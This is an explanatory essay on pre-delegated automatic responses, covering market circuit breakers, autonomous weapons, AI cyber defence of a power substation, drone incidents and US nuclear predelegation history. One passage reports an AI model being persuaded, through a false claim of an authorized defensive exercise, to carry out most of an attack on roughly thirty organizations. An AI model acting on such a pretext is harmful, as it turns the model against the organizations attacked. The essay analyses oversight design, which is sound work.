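# Standing Authorizations and Pre-Delegated Automatic Responses for Defensive AI

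## What a standing authorization is

A standing authorization is permission that an institution gives in advance for a specified response to a specified event. When the event happens, the response may follow at once without new approval. The permission lasts until it expires or someone withdraws it. Stock exchanges use standing authorizations to stop trading in a crash, and armed forces use them to let a soldier, a ship's gun or a missile battery fire on an attacker. Some researchers now want something similar for artificial intelligence (AI) that defends computer networks, because an attack can move faster than people can approve a response.

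*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes an intruder who sends malicious commands to an electricity substation's protection relays, the devices that disconnect a line when a fault appears. The network's monitoring software detects the pattern and rates it a high-confidence threat. A person or an automated system must then cut off the affected part of the network before failures spread, and the paper suggests there may be only milliseconds to do so. Even a slower attack that allowed ten seconds would hardly leave time for a phone call.

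The utility that runs the grid could insist on case-by-case approval, in which a human must approve each act before it happens. An operator reads the alert, considers whether a maintenance crew might have sent the odd commands, and finds someone with the authority to disconnect a substation. Having a person examine the actual case is very useful, but the procedure takes minutes to hours.

The utility could instead install an AI system and let it act on its own judgment. The system would decide what counts as an attack and how drastically to respond, up to blacking out a district to save the rest. That would be fast enough, but the utility's staff would have decided only which product to buy, and nothing about the substations.

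A standing authorization lies between the two. Suppose that months before the attack, the utility's managers and engineers agree on a rule. If the monitoring software classifies commands to the relays as hostile, above a set level of confidence, it may isolate that segment of the network for up to thirty minutes, but it may not touch the relays themselves. (Software typically may not alter relay settings today without a human's authorization, according to Yazdinejad and colleagues.) The software can then respond at machine speed, but the managers have approved a response to a type of event without seeing this particular one. If the odd commands came from a contractor's badly configured laptop, the software would still isolate the segment.

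### The six parts

Like the utility's rule, any complete standing authorization has six parts: a grantor; a holder, which is the person or system permitted to carry out the response; a trigger, which is the condition that sets off the response; the permitted response itself; limits on the response's target, place, size, duration and reversibility; and an expiry date, a review, or both. The trigger and limits let the grantor control when the holder acts and how far the response can go.

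The market-wide circuit breaker is a good example because all six parts are public. Under this rule, every US stock exchange stops trading when prices fall by a set amount in one day. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE)'s *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains how it works. *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) gives the terms on which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved it.

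| Part | The US market-wide trading halt |
|---|---|
| Who grants it | The SEC, which approves a rule that the exchanges propose |
| Who or what holds it | The exchanges, largely through automatic systems |
| Trigger | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close |
| Permitted response | Stop trading |
| Limits | At 7% and 13%: at least 15 minutes, once a day for each level, and only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. At 20%: the rest of the trading day |
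| Expiry and review | No expiry since March 2022. The exchanges must take part in tests, report to the SEC within six months of any halt, and review the rule after a 5% fall |

The holder matters more than the table suggests. In March 2020 the index hit the 7% trigger on four days, and each time the stock exchanges' systems sent out the halt messages. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where futures on the same index trade, did not take the data feed that carried those messages. Its staff waited for word on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand, about a minute after each trigger. According to the NYSE's account in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The CME's staff had the same trigger and the same response as the stock exchanges, so the delay came from having people carry out the response.

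The last row reflects how the current triggers became permanent. They began as a pilot with an end date, which the exchanges had to keep postponing. When the NYSE asked to make the rule permanent, the SEC opened proceedings because the proposal included no continuing check on whether the design still suited the market. The exchange added the reports and reviews, and the SEC then allowed the end date to be dropped. That seems the right order, because once a permission has no expiry, only the reviews can keep it from continuing indefinitely.

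### Who or what can hold one

Some standing authorizations give a person permission to act but leave that person to judge whether the conditions for acting have been met. In nuclear predelegation, a national leader lets a lower-ranking commander decide, without asking again, whether to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and how armed forces may use force, leave a soldier to judge whether an approaching person shows hostile intent, the threat of imminent force that may justify firing first. The commander and the soldier can also decline to act.

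A machine that executes a fixed rule does none of that. The circuit breaker compares one number with another and stops the market. Security teams have long used scripts and "playbooks" that run a set reply to a set alarm. An automatic response is one that a machine carries out when its trigger occurs, with no human decision on the individual case. The people who wrote the rule made every decision in it, and anyone who reads the rule can work out what the machine will do. Holders belong in this group because they lack discretion, so the CME staff who stopped trading by hand belong here more than with the nuclear commander.

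An AI that chooses among permitted responses fits neither description. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish older automation, which executes actions that people approved beforehand, from what they call agentic AI, which weighs the context and picks one of several permissible responses. At the substation, the AI might isolate a network segment, reroute the control traffic, block outside addresses or set up decoys for the intruder. The utility has approved these options but not the AI's choice among them, which it makes within milliseconds.

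Weapons that select their own targets are decades old. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the US Navy's CAPTOR, a mine fielded in 1979 that sat anchored in deep water, listened for hostile submarines, and released a torpedo when it heard one. CAPTOR could respond in only one way, so its designers left open only whether and when it would fire. An AI defender can also choose how to respond, which changes the position of whoever grants the authority.

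The grantor can no longer foresee the result by reading the permission. Four kinds of response across twenty network segments make eighty possible actions, and more than six thousand ways of taking two of them in order. Each action may be harmless on its own, but Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, points out that the harm in machine-speed operations often comes from the sequence, which a check on single actions cannot catch.

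An AI holder is also open to persuasion. In Oktenli's example, an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, a state-linked group convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of attacking roughly thirty organizations. Someone could feed a circuit breaker false prices, but nobody could persuade it to halt at 4%. People also fall for such stories, but a commander who did would have to answer for it afterwards, whereas responsibility for an AI's choice is spread across the designers, the vendor, the operators and the owner.

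The agentic systems that Yazdinejad and colleagues describe also learn, adapting their later assessments to the outcomes of earlier ones, so after a year the holder may behave differently from the system that the institution tested and approved.

Discretion can still be useful. A fixed rule cuts off the segment for every alarm, however minor, while a system that can read the context might choose a milder response that is sufficient. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes a related case for weapons. According to an analysis he cites, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from target misidentification, mostly by human operators. Better software could plausibly reduce these errors, though that is a hope about future systems, not a documented result. AI that freely chooses its defense is also not yet common. In July 2026, Yazdinejad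 and colleagues described fully agentic defense as largely conceptual or at an early stage, with most real deployments, especially in critical infrastructure, still under tight predefined rules. They are concerned that discretion is growing within those rules.

### From detection to action, and where a human can stand

Any defense has four steps, whoever holds the authority: detecting, identifying, deciding and acting. Military writers call this a "detect-to-engage sequence" or a kill chain. At the substation, detecting means noticing unusual commands. Identifying means working out that they come from an intruder and not from an engineer's mistake. Deciding means choosing isolation as the response, and acting means cutting the connection. A false alarm, in which the trigger fires though there is no attack, is usually a failure of identification, because the software has detected real commands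 but misread them.

With a standing authorization, people decide how to respond to an attack before it is detected, rather than after. When an attack arrives, the system only has to recognize it as an event the authorization covers, which is why the trigger matters so much. An AI that chooses among responses is an odd case, because it makes part of the decision during the attack, with no human making that choice.

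With a "human in the loop," a person must approve each response before the system acts. The system waits for the person's answer, which is the purpose of the arrangement and also its weakness. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* warns that an adversary that drops this approval step acts at machine speed while the defender waits. The article applies this argument only to a narrow class of decisions and defends human judgment for most others.

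A human can instead supervise an automatic mode, in which the machine goes through the whole chain unless the person watching intervenes. This is called "human on the loop." Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, has an automatic mode for raids too large for its operators to handle one target at a time. Naval point defense weapons, which protect a single ship from incoming missiles and aircraft at short range, can also fire automatically while sailors watch and can stop them.

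A human can also write the rule and then take no part in applying it, as with the circuit breaker. People may well be watching the market when it falls, but trading halts without any action from them.

US military policy has its own names for these arrangements. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves once activated. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security) roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to the human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons to the human on the loop. The match is loose because a semi-autonomous missile may finish its attack unattended once an operator has chosen its target. Also, under the directive's 2023 definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates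 guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon with a human override still counts as autonomous. The wording may change again, since a White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

This policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which is looser than the human in the loop that many people believe it demands (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). To defend the looser standard, Work gives the example of a US bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds an armored vehicle within seconds. Having a person approve each strike would take 40 operators. In his view, the human decision to launch is enough, provided that the attack stays within the bounds its authorizers set. Others dispute that a decision made so far ahead of the act still counts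 as a human one.

The degree of human control over a machine is often adjustable. The Altius, a drone made by the US defense company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, but an operator makes the final call on each target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. An authorization therefore has to specify the degree of human control as well as the response. The Department of Defense did something like this in the 2012 version of the directive. It allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets in the local defense of manned bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but barred them from selecting people as targets.

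The speed that makes supervised systems attractive can also leave the supervisor no time to intervene. Oktenli argues that any action a machine completes before the supervisor can intervene was "in practice, taken without authority." That goes too far where someone authorized the action in advance and within limits. He is right about the supervisor, who has no effect on the first action in such a case but may still affect what follows. A person who could not have stopped the software from isolating the substation can look at the logs, see the contractor's laptop, and reconnect the segment two minutes later. A missile strike cannot be reversed, so the supervisor can only prevent the next launch.

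## Deciding whether to authorize a response in advance

An institution that approves a response in advance gives up the chance to review each case before acting. That is worth doing only if a person would decide too late and enough of the alarms are real. Simple arithmetic can test both conditions, and sometimes it shows that a better sensor or a stronger roof would be a better choice.

### The time test

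The time test compares the interval between detection and harm with the time a person needs to decide. For example, if a ship's radar stands 20 m above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 m, the Earth's curvature hides the missile until it is close. A common approximation, which allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere, gives the detection range in kilometers as 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in meters. In this case, the range is about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes about 32 seconds.

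The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose that the ship must destroy the missile at least 3 km away because wreckage keeps flying, that its interceptor averages 600 m/s, and that its equipment takes 10 seconds to track the contact and propose an identification. These round numbers do not describe any real ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 92 s | 32 s |
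| Minus the missile's last 3 km | 10 s | 4 s |
| Minus the interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Minus tracking and identification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a person | 67 s | 13 s |

An officer at the console who already has authority to fire can do a lot in 67 seconds, but probably can't reach a headquarters ashore and explain the situation. Thirteen seconds is enough for someone already watching the screen to say yes or no.

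The crew has those 13 seconds only if the first interceptor hits. To have time to see a miss, which might take five seconds, and fire again, the crew has to attempt the first interception about 11.5 km from the ship. The interceptor takes 19 seconds to get there, and the faster missile reaches the same point 19 seconds after it appears, so the crew would have to launch at the moment of detection. Against the slower missile, a two-shot plan still leaves a person 52 seconds to decide.

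Human crews are slower than the table assumes. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a presentation for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that a Patriot crew takes roughly 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds to identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the data, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds before firing. Iraq's Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes, so even a slow crew could fire before impact. The same crew would have little or no time against the slower sea-skimmer and would be far too late for the faster one. The estimates are crude and come from a different weapon, but identification, the step a person is there to get right, varies most in duration.

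For the utility in the earlier example, the time test depends on how long staff have between detecting an intruder and losing a substation. People in computer security sometimes measure the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it instead. The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, which found that the average for this second interval fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and projected that it would fall below an hour by the end of that year. This is a good reason to install patches faster, perhaps under a standing rule, but the utility can't use it to work out how long its staff have to respond to an intruder.

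### The error test

Even when nobody has time to ask, an automatic response may do more harm than the attacks it stops. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the harm averted by not waiting, and C the harm of a false response. Acting at once gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It beats waiting when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C/(B + C)

If B is ten times C, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. A defender who acts just above that threshold will be wrong about ten times out of eleven and still do better on average than one who waits.

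B covers only the harm that waiting would allow, so it is easy to overstate. Bertuccelli compared the thousands of deaths that might follow if a Patriot crew failed to launch with the fewer than ten if the crew shot down a friendly aircraft. Taking 1,000 deaths against 10 gives a bar of about 1%, which would justify firing at almost anything. But if the missile is three minutes away and the crew needs 100 seconds, the crew can check the target and still fire. Waiting then leads to few deaths or none, so B falls close to zero and the bar rises toward 100%, which is why the time test comes first.

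Similarly, C should count only the harm that a human check would have prevented. In February 2026 US border officers, with the Pentagon's permission, used a laser to shoot down what they took for a Mexican cartel's drone. The object appears to have been a party balloon, according to an unnamed official cited in NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). People had approved the use of the laser, but this did not prevent the mistake.

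Intuition misleads people most when they estimate p. Suppose software detects 99% of hostile contacts and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. Whether its alarms are nearly always real, as most people would assume, depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of contacts that are hostile.

| Hostile contacts | Real alarms per million contacts | False alarms per million contacts | p |
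|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | about 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 1,000 | about 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | about 1,000 | about 0.1% |

With the bar at 9.1%, the software should act without waiting when one contact in 1,000 is hostile, but it falls just short when one in 10,000 is. Catching every hostile contact would raise p in the middle row by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while cutting false alarms to a tenth of their number would raise it to about 50%. A buyer should therefore ask about false alarms before the detection rate.

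The same rule can thus be wrong in peacetime and right under attack, even with the same software. An authorization needs one condition for switching it on, separate from the trigger for each response, and another for switching it off. The base rate also varies by place. A laser on the Mexican border brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to military officials cited in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026). Drones are evidently common there, so an alarm is more likely to be real than the same alarm over Kansas. How much more likely depends on how many balloons and birds set off the system in the same two weeks.

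Someone has to decide when to change the level of automation. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, discuss a general's remark that Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, could become more automated as a threat accelerates. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens once an adversary has learned what triggers the change. A person can usually make this decision, because the general level of danger tends to change over hours or days even when each attack takes seconds. The evidence should also come from outside the sensor that raises the alarms, for example from intelligence or from attacks on other sites. Otherwise a burst of false alarms from a faulty sensor would seem to prove that a war had begun.

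War also puts more friendly aircraft in the sky, however, so not every alarm becomes more believable. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Friendly traffic can also lead crews to miss a real attack. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. Gopalaswamy and Dant recount that nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers. Whoever activates a wartime authorization should estimate p again with the friendly traffic included.

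### Langley and Port Shuaiba

Having no clear authority also has drawbacks. For 17 nights in December 2023, drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to dozens of F-22 fighters. In CBS News' *How the U.S. is confronting the threat posed by drones*, General Mark Kelly, the highest-ranking officer there to witness them, describes 20 to 30 sightings an evening, with aircraft ranging from small quadcopters to something the size of a small car. Nobody brought one down, and the Air Force moved some of the F-22s to another base for their protection. More than a year later, investigators still could not say who had sent the drones. A Biden White House official thought hobbyists were probably responsible, but General Glen VanHerck, who commanded North American air defense at the time, doubted it because of the size of some of the drones and how long the flights went on.

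Gopalaswamy and Dant write that no one had the authority to act. The Pentagon's spokeswoman said, in WHRO's *The Pentagon confirmed a swarm of drones violated Langley airspace* (2024), that the commander could engage any drone that threatened the base, although a response on US soil required more coordination. She added that the drones had shown no apparent hostile intent. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the commander had permission to stop an attack and these drones appeared only to be watching.

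The wider rules were confusing. A US law, section 130i of title 10, lets the military use counter-drone equipment at sites that it has designated as serving one of nine missions, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defense. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had more than 20 documents on the subject, some of them contradictory, that a large percentage of installations lacked approval to use the equipment, and that officials had to buy and test it before they could apply. Every base kept the right to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Bloomberg Government's *More Power to Shoot Down Drones Over Bases Urged by US General* (2025) reports that the head of US Northern Command told senators in February 2025 that about half of bases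 could shoot down threatening drones. Outside Langley's perimeter, responsibility passed to the Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FBI and the local police, with no single agency in charge.

The Pentagon has since widened the permission. According to *US base commanders to have more say in defeating drone intrusions* (Fletcher, 2026), guidance the defense secretary signed in December 2025 treats any unauthorized drone flight near a base as a surveillance threat, even before the drone crosses the perimeter. A swarm like Langley's would now count as a threat from the first evening. The guidance also drops the "fence-line" limits and requires each commander to submit a defense plan within 60 days.

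The Langley case supports deciding on a response in advance but gives little reason to automate it. The drones returned every evening 30 to 45 minutes after sunset, so officials had all day to approve a response for the coming night, and the White House held meetings on the subject. But officials had not settled who could act, against what, and with which weapon. A standing authorization could have settled this and still left a human to approve each shot.

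Authority alone would not have been enough, though. The radars of the North American air defense command were built to detect high-altitude attacks and could not pick up low-flying drones that people on the ground could see. VanHerck also pointed out that a defender must first make sure that the target is not a civilian airplane, and then weigh the danger to the public of firing missiles at home. Under the error test, holding fire may well have been right, because the drones were doing limited harm and a missile fired over a populated coast might have done a great deal.

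Detection was the missing element at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a US command post at the port, killing six soldiers and wounding more than 30. In December, reporters obtained the Army's heavily redacted review. No radar or other defense detected the drone, and no alarm sounded before the impact, according to the Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). A person familiar with the findings told The Washington Post that the drone was a jet-powered Shahed that dove vertically onto the building, according to News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026).

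Faster authority could not have helped, because the defenders had detected nothing to act on. According to the Army's report, as described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, US and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian strikes in those opening hours, so the region's defenses were working against what they could detect.

The Army concluded that "every effort" had gone into protecting the troops, but many of the survivors disagree. Several soldiers said in sworn statements that they had asked in vain for a counter-drone system, according to the Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*. One said the Army had called such a system "not a priority" for the site. They had also seen quadcopters hovering over the port the night before, apparently studying it, and had no means to shoot them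 down and no clear plan for dealing with them. A dedicated system might have spotted the Shahed as well, which would be a reason to buy equipment and place it sensibly, whoever holds the authority to fire.

### Alternatives to try first

Earlier warning can remove the need for advance authority. If the ship's navy keeps a radar aircraft at 3,000 m, the same formula gives a detection range of about 235 km against the sea-skimming missile. The ship then has about 13 minutes against the slower missile and more than four and a half against the faster one, enough for an officer to consult someone. The navy must keep an aircraft in the air whenever the ship is in danger, and it still needs a rule for when the aircraft is absent.

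A warning is also much safer to automate than a weapon. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection with no human in the chain, because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. People sent to shelter for nothing lose some time and sleep. If the harm averted in a real attack is a thousand times greater than that loss, a warning is justified even when the chance of a real attack is only about 0.1%.

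Those costs add up when an alert lasts for hours. At Port Shuaiba, soldiers had sheltered since 7 a.m. when the loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38. The drone struck about 20 minutes later, after many of them had taken off their protective gear. A strong roof has the advantage that nobody has to decide when to use it. Soldiers at the port had asked for overhead cover for the tin-roofed command post, but the Army sent the resources to another site. The Pentagon's newer guidance recommends physical protection for bases, including nets and roofs, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones*.

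Moving forces out of the way can also work, as it did for Langley's F-22s, if the new place is safer. The soldiers who died in Kuwait had moved from a nearby Army base to the port as commanders spread out their forces ahead of expected Iranian counterattacks. Planners had thought a commercial harbor would deter Iran from striking.

A defender that must act fast can often choose an action that a person can undo. The Cipher Brief argues for rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions, and the error test supports that distinction. Suppose that isolating part of the substation's network for thirty minutes does a hundredth of the harm it would avert in a real attack. Isolation is then justified when p is above about 1%. An alarm with a p of 9.0% easily meets that threshold, though it narrowly fails to justify a response whose B is ten times its C. The software can cut the connection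 at once, and an engineer then has half an hour to check the alarm.

Such holding measures still do harm. The FAA closed the airspace around El Paso, Texas, soon after the supposed drone was shot in February 2026. It reopened the airspace within hours, but medical evacuation flights had to divert to a city about 45 miles away. Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*, counted two such closures in Texas within a month, both after lasers were deployed. Repetition is also a problem for the utility, because an intruder who learned that a few odd commands would isolate a segment for thirty minutes could send them every half hour and keep it cut off all day. The rule should therefore limit how many times the software may isolate the same segment before an engineer has looked at the alarms.

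## Choosing who may give and who may hold the authority: nuclear weapons

An institution that approves a response in advance must choose who may use that permission. In the 1950s, U.S. President Dwight Eisenhower secretly allowed a few top commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first. Historians can trace much of this predelegation because the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, spent years pressing the government to release the papers.

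### Air defense first

Eisenhower began with air defense, where the need for speed was clearest. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers he had appointed advised that nuclear warheads should become the main armament against Soviet bombers, and that the military needed "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads." Antiaircraft weapons of the time were inaccurate, and a nuclear blast could destroy a bomber without a direct hit. The panel expected little harm on the ground, since the warheads would explode at high altitude and together would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb. In the error test's terms, the panel claimed that B was enormous and C was small. Eisenhower signed the authorization in April 1956. By 1961 air-defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had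 Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted the defenses around Florida to use conventional warheads unless actions elsewhere showed that a wider attack had begun. General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defense, reminded them that he already had authority to use nuclear weapons and that most Nike-Hercules missile batteries had only nuclear warheads. He was largely right about the batteries, with only two conventional warheads at each of 34 sites. The battalion on its way to Miami could obey the restriction because all 72 of its missiles carried conventional warheads, but most other batteries could have done little except fire a nuclear weapon or hold fire. Whoever grants an authority should check that the holder also has the equipment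 for a milder response.

### The authorization of May 1957

On May 22, 1957, Eisenhower signed a much broader authorization. It covered attacks on the United States by sea as well as by air, attacks on US forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the American mainland. It could not take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them, which took until 1959.

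*Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarizes a February 1957 draft of the limits under discussion. A commander could use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time for one. He could not use them against a minor attack or to protect minor forces. He had to limit the size and number of weapons, and the choice of military targets, to what was necessary, and report to the president immediately afterwards. The second condition is looser than the first because it depends on the commander's own opinion of whether there is time to call, whereas others can check whether a telephone line was broken.

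Defining an attack was difficult. In 1958, James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed a draft of the instructions. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, he pointed out that the draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat," yet gave as an example one submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead. He also noted that permission to strike attacking forces inside Soviet territory could turn a defense of US troops into something equivalent to retaliation.

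Eisenhower went through the drafts of the instructions himself. According to Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, he said at a June 1958 meeting that giving the authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out." He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody. He later asked the deputy secretary of defense to meet the commanders in person and make sure they understood the instructions in the same way.

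The final text, revised until May 1960, allowed nuclear use if a submarine launched missiles at the United States, if a nuclear attack struck the country, or if Soviet or Chinese forces made a major attack on major US forces overseas. The attackers did not have to use nuclear weapons, so if Soviet-bloc armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. His authority would end as soon as he could reach the president or a successor.

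Instructions for individual commanders followed. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces what survives of the order to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles. The order required the command's chief to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation." Retaliation remained the president's decision unless communication with him had become impossible.

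### A silent line as evidence of war

The order to the commander in the Atlantic covered the case in which he lost contact with Washington and did not know why. He had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. Censors have removed much of the surrounding text, including most of the procedure. But the remaining passage suggests that lost contact could count as evidence for both conditions, that an attack was under way and that the president was out of reach.

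Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a consultant and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that communications there failed during part of every day. If the line failed once a day and the chance of a surprise attack was as high as one in ten each year, only about one silence in 3,650 would come from an attack, so p would be about 0.03%. The Atlantic procedure would have raised p by making the commander try other channels, but a storm or a solar flare can disrupt several radio links at once.

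In *Ellsberg U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia* (2017), Ellsberg also said that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had passed his authority to the Seventh Fleet, and that officers there had passed it further down. According to Papers Past's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, he described one such case at a news conference during the Carter presidency. A major at Kunsan in South Korea had 12 aircraft in 1960, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt he could order them to attack targets in the Soviet Union and China.

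This account rests on Ellsberg's testimony, and believing that one has authority is different from having it. Official papers show that the 1957 authorization let the authority extend down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. The Seventh Fleet's commander was therefore at the lowest permitted level, and a major with 12 aircraft was far below it. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower said in December 1958 that he did not want his top commanders to pass the authority on, even to the permitted level, without specific presidential approval.

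His secrecy may have made that rule harder to enforce, because an officer who had never seen the instructions could not tell whether his superior was exceeding them. Ellsberg added that the delegations stayed the same even after communications in the Pacific improved. An expiry date would have forced someone to ask whether the original reason still held.

### Kennedy and Johnson

Eisenhower and his staff showed John F. Kennedy the advance authorizations on January 19, 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration. Later that month McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on the commander's own initiative. Kennedy still left the instructions in force. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, attributes this to Kennedy's reluctance to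 overrule a major military decision by Eisenhower, who had commanded the D-Day landings.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, concluded by January 1963 that predelegation was against the national interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. His worry had some basis, since in June 1960 a burst helium tank had started a fire that engulfed a nuclear-armed missile in New Jersey. The warhead did not detonate, but a commander who lost contact with Washington that day and heard of a blast at a nuclear site might have thought an attack had begun. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve updated predelegation instructions, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) records.

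Bundy summarized that version for Johnson in September 1964, in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or through space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
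| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US, for which the commander would retaliate | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort consistent with preserving his command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

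The freedom to act shrinks as the expected harm to civilians grows. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that nuclear use was much less serious if it hit only military forces. Limiting an authority this way is sensible, although a Soviet commander who saw nuclear explosions at sea might not have considered them less serious.

In October 1968, Clark Clifford, then secretary of defense, told Johnson that the standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack while the president was dead or missing. The orders made no allowance for a small or accidental attack, or for an attack by only one of the two countries. Clifford recommended allowing a limited response against the country responsible, and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the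 Meeting* (1968), Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and added, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson signed the change the next day.

In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, Burr (2012) cannot say why officials waited so long, although McNamara had argued for more flexible war plans for years. Bundy's summary had listed only the Soviet Union as a target of retaliation, so a president who relied on it would not have learned that China was also a target.

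Under Clifford's changes, commanders also received a second document listing US agreements with foreign governments on nuclear weapons. Some allies had to consent before the United States could use bases on their soil, and the president could not delegate that consent because it was theirs to give. The new instructions for four major commands also specified how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he became unavailable.

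### Further delegation and physical locks

This last provision addresses two risks. If a grantor bars all further delegation, an enemy can cancel the authority by killing its holder. If holders may pass it on freely, more people could make a mistake. Suppose each holder independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of using the weapons wrongly. With ten holders, the chance that at least one does is about 1% a year, and with a hundred it is about 9.5%. A named deputy who takes over only when the commander is dead or out of contact adds much less risk than a second person who can act at any time.

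An order against passing on authority works only if people obey it. A permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, keeps the weapon from arming without the right code even if someone disobeys the order. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for US weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. If the bombs at Kunsan had had them, the major there could not have used the bombs with his 12 aircraft unless someone sent him the codes.

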